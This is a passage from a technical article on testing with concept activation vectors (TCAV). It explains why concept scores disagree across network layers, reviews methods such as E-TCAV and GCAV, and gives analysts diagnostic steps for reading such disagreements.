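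An earlier control gave the opposite result, and the end-of-region layers outperformed the comparison layer in 94.5% of trials. But that control removed the direction at only one comparison layer, while the main version removed it at several. Comparisons of layers for removal should match the number of layers as well as their depth.

These trials also measured separation at the final layer, not the models' answers, so they show how well removal erases a concept but not whether the model uses it. A late layer is good for erasing a concept because little can restore it afterwards, but an earlier layer may be better for changing behaviour because the change can affect more of the model.

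Henry's companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), reports that removing a concept is about equally effective across layers in models that encode concepts redundantly, while in other models the removal must target particular layers. The paper had predicted that the middle of a region would be the best place to intervene, but the results did not support this. An analyst who wants to intervene should therefore run a separate sweep across layers that measures the intended effect.

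### What it would take for two layers to agree

Different layers can also give different TCAV scores for the same concept and class. Let f be the part of the network between two layers, u the CAV at the earlier layer and v the CAV at the later one. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs consistent if adding them has the same effect for every activation a of the earlier layer:

f(a + u) = f(a) + v

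They prove that a differentiable f can satisfy this condition only if it has the form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where M is a non-zero matrix, b is a constant and g is periodic, which means that g(a + u) = g(a).

A short argument shows why. Choose any matrix M for which Mu = v, and define g(a) = f(a) − Ma. Then

g(a + u) = f(a) + v − Ma − v = g(a)

so what remains of f after subtracting the linear part repeats with every step of u. In the other direction, any f of this form satisfies the condition with v = Mu, as long as Mu is not zero.

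A network could in principle compute a periodic function, but Nicolson and colleagues consider this unlikely because the period would have to match the CAV exactly. Without a periodic part, f must be linear plus a constant, which rules out ordinary nonlinear operations. For example, if f(a) = max(0, a) and u = 1, adding u to a raises the output by 1 when a = 2, by 0.5 when a = −0.5, and by 0 when a = −3, so no single v can match all three.

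The theorem sets a much stricter standard than TCAV needs. If h₁ and h₂ are the parts of the network after the earlier and later layer, the chain rule gives

∇h₁(a) · u = ∇h₂(f(a)) · J(a)u

where J(a) is the matrix of derivatives of f at a. Testing u at the earlier layer is therefore the same as testing J(a)u at the later one. The scores differ only because the separately trained v is not J(a)u, which also changes from image to image. Two inconsistent CAVs can still give the same TCAV score if both directions raise the output for the same share of images.

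Nicolson and colleagues measured how closely the effects of "striped" CAVs at different layers of a ResNet-50 matched. The CAVs matched better than random directions did, but some error remained even when the researchers optimised the later vector to reproduce the effect of the earlier one.

Concept directions also change a lot in language models, where they are easy to compare because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer. Henry found an average cosine of 0.285, ignoring sign, between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of a region. Estimation error probably explains little of this change, since directions estimated from each half of the data had a cosine of about 0.97 with each other in most models. However, the comparison between halves used peak layers, where the direction is easiest to estimate. A change in direction also doesn't prove that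 the meaning changed, since a model can encode the same property differently at different layers.

### How often layers disagree

TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other even when the probes are accurate. In the ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. The TCAV scores at the last of these layers suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but the scores at earlier layers suggested that the network was not sensitive to stripes for these classes.

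Some scores implied opposite effects at different layers. In a network trained on the artificial Elements images, "cross" seemed to raise the output for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next. In the melanoma classifier, a visible ruler seemed to make a malignant diagnosis more likely at one layer and less likely at a later one. The accuracies of the two sets of CAVs differed by less than 1%, so choosing the layer with the more accurate probe would not have resolved the disagreement.

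To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues count how many of the layers with significant results have a TCAV score above the random baseline. If q is that share, the consistency score is

|2(q − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. If six of eight layers are above the baseline and two are below, the score is 0.5.

| | Elements network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
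|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Score of 0.5 or lower | 23% | 14% |
| Score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If eight layers each fell above or below the baseline at random, their average agreement score would be 0.27. Layers therefore agree much more often than they would by chance, but an analyst who tests dozens of concepts should still expect several serious conflicts. The agreement score also ignores how far each layer is from the baseline, so layer scores of 0.55 and 0.95 count as full agreement if the baseline is 0.5.

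Agreement between layers doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, either. In the melanoma classifier, many clinical concepts had consistent TCAV scores, but Nicolson and colleagues judged their CAVs too inaccurate or too entangled to interpret. If the concept examples contain a confounding feature, the CAVs at every layer can pick it up and produce consistent but wrong scores.

### Why the score can only be 0 or 1 at the penultimate layer

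At the penultimate layer, the output for class k is a weighted sum of the activation:

h_k(a) = w_k · a + b_k

The directional derivative is therefore w_k · v for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem and uses it to save time by replacing the gradient calculation for each image with a single dot product.

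The same holds for any layer with only linear steps after it, including the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which feeds into average pooling. Nicolson and colleagues left that layer out of their tests for this reason. The result applies to the class output before the network converts it into a probability, and only if the output step is linear. RoBERTa, a language model that Aslam and colleagues tested as a text classifier, has a nonlinear step in its final classifier, so they took the activations after that step.

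Published scores at such layers can still lie between 0 and 1, because researchers average over many CAVs. At the last convolutional layer of InceptionV3, an image classifier, Aslam and colleagues report a score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507 for "necktie" and the class "not blond", exactly what 16 ones and 14 zeros would give. The 30 CAVs do not establish whether the effect is positive or negative. The score also contains no information about differences between images, so it does not show that neckties matter for about half of them.

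### How much of the disagreement comes from the probe

Those 30 CAVs came from support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers whose boundary depends mainly on the examples closest to it, so a different set of random negatives can change the direction considerably. Aslam and colleagues compared SVMs with a method that, for yes-or-no labels, is equivalent to taking the mean difference. Averages change less from one random set to another, and the mean-difference scores varied less between runs in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-50 and skin images, the standard deviation fell from 0.268 to 0.111.

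They then measured how well earlier layers agreed with the penultimate one. For each concept, they calculated agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores, then averaged this over concepts. They tested three image networks on four datasets each and RoBERTa on one, which gives 52 results for the four layers before the penultimate one. Agreement was above 0.75 in 42 of them with mean differences and in 29 with SVMs.

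The choice of probe therefore explains part of the disagreement, but the figures make the layers look more alike than they are. A layer that gave every concept a score of 0.5 would still have an agreement of at least 0.5, so 0.75 is only halfway between that and perfect agreement. Some of the agreement is also a mathematical consequence of using mean differences instead of SVM directions. If the steps between two layers are linear, passing the earlier layer's mean difference through them gives exactly the later layer's, and the two have the same effect on the output. The steps from the last convolutional layer to the pooled layer after it are linear in both ResNet-50 and InceptionV3.

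There are also large exceptions. The table shows agreement with the penultimate layer in ResNet-50 for the concept "stripes" and several ImageNet animal classes.

| Layers before the penultimate one | Mean difference | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

Here the SVM gives higher agreement, and agreement falls quickly with distance between layers for both methods. In DenseNet121, another image classifier, mean differences gave an agreement of only 0.20 on the celebrity photographs, even for the nearest layer.

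Aslam and colleagues recommend using the penultimate layer's score in place of scores from all of the last five layers, with SVMs as the probes for complex datasets such as ImageNet. This can save time, but an analyst who chooses the probe that gives the most agreement between layers can no longer cite that agreement as evidence. The analyst should choose the probe by another criterion, such as accuracy on examples that separate the concept from features that usually appear with it. Testing at least one earlier layer is also useful, because the penultimate score can only be 0 or 1 and so cannot show whether a concept matters for some images and not for others.

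### Fusing the layers into one vector

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the CAVs of many layers into one global CAV to try to remove the disagreement between layers. An autoencoder for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs to a common size. A second network brings the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together, and a third combines them into a single vector. Each layer's decoder then turns the global vector back into a direction at that layer, and the analyst computes TCAV scores as usual.

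In three image networks, the scores varied less across layers for all nine class-concept pairs. In GoogleNet, the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019 for "dotted" and "zebra", and from 0.185 to 0.042 for "striped" and "zebra".

This reduction is weak evidence that the new scores are better, because the method trains for it directly. The network that combines the vectors minimises

3 × (variance of the TCAV scores across layers) + 1 × (1 − cosine similarity to the layer's aligned CAV)

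A vector that scored 0.5 everywhere and had no relation to the concept would minimize the variance term. The similarity term is meant to prevent this. When the researchers left such terms out, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. Low variance alone therefore doesn't show whether a vector measures the concept more cleanly or has lost it.

In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" had a slightly higher average score for "zebra" than "striped" did before fusion (0.618 against 0.601), although He et al. regard "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras. After fusion, the averages were 0.628 for "zigzagged" and 0.600 for "striped", and both scores varied much less across layers. If "zigzagged" was a false result, fusion made it look more reliable.

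Fusion seems to give some protection against tampering. He et al. altered the example images for "dotted" to raise its score at one layer of GoogleNet. The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, and the fused score from 0.38 to 0.49. But the average fused score across all layers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and this was only one attack on one concept.

Whether enforcing agreement helps depends on why the layers disagreed. If every layer represents the same concept and the CAVs differ only by random error, combining them can cancel some of that error. If an early CAV represents a texture and a late one an animal, the network may be sensitive to only one of them, and the fused vector would hide that difference. The training penalises variance across layers whether it comes from random error or from real differences in what the CAVs represent. A better test would use networks whose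 dependence on each concept is known, as in Elements, and check whether the fused scores match that dependence more closely than the original ones.

### How to read a disagreement

The analyst can usually narrow down the cause of a disagreement before deciding whether to combine layers.

| What the analyst finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores vary as much between CAVs at one layer as between layers | Probe noise |
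| Scores are stable at each layer, but the probes respond to different images | The content of the concept changes with depth |
| The probes respond to the same images, but removal changes the output only at the earlier layer | The concept is still present but no longer used |

Probe noise is the easiest cause of disagreement to check. Suppose the TCAV scores at two layers are 0.8 and 0.4, each from a single SVM, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.27. The difference of 0.4 then has a standard error of 0.27 × √2 = 0.38, so it could easily be due to chance. With 30 CAVs at each layer, the standard error falls to 0.07, and the same difference is too large to be explained by chance differences between negative sets. The analyst should resample the positive examples too, because any peculiarities of those images affect all 30 CAVs if they are trained on the same positives.

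If the difference persists, the next step is to find out what each probe detects. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly activated the CAV for "car" at successive layers of ResNet-50. The images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars. A network can be sensitive to cars but not to boxes, so two different scores may both be correct. The analyst can test this explanation by running both probes on photographs of box-shaped objects other than cars and of cars with unusual shapes. If it holds, the analyst should name the two CAVs differently and report both scores instead of averaging them.

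A concept can also remain in the activations after the network has finished using it. Suppose an early layer contains only s, the amount of stripes, while a later layer contains both s and z = max(0, s − 1), and the output is z. A probe can read s perfectly at either layer. Setting s to zero at the early layer makes the output zero, but setting it to zero at the later layer doesn't change the output, because the network has already computed z. The network therefore used stripes between the two layers.

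In practice, a CAV at the later layer may point partly towards z, since striped images have more of both s and z. Removing the CAV's direction would then change the output even though the network no longer uses s. The tests for entangled directions therefore have to come before concluding whether the network still uses s.

The opposite pattern, in which removal works only at the later layer, is harder to interpret. The network may not yet have computed the concept at the earlier layer in the form it later uses, or it may rebuild the concept from other features after the removal. To distinguish these cases, the analyst can remove the direction at the earlier layer and train a new probe at the later one. If the new probe can still detect the concept, the later layers have recovered it, and the failed removal is not evidence that the network does not use it.
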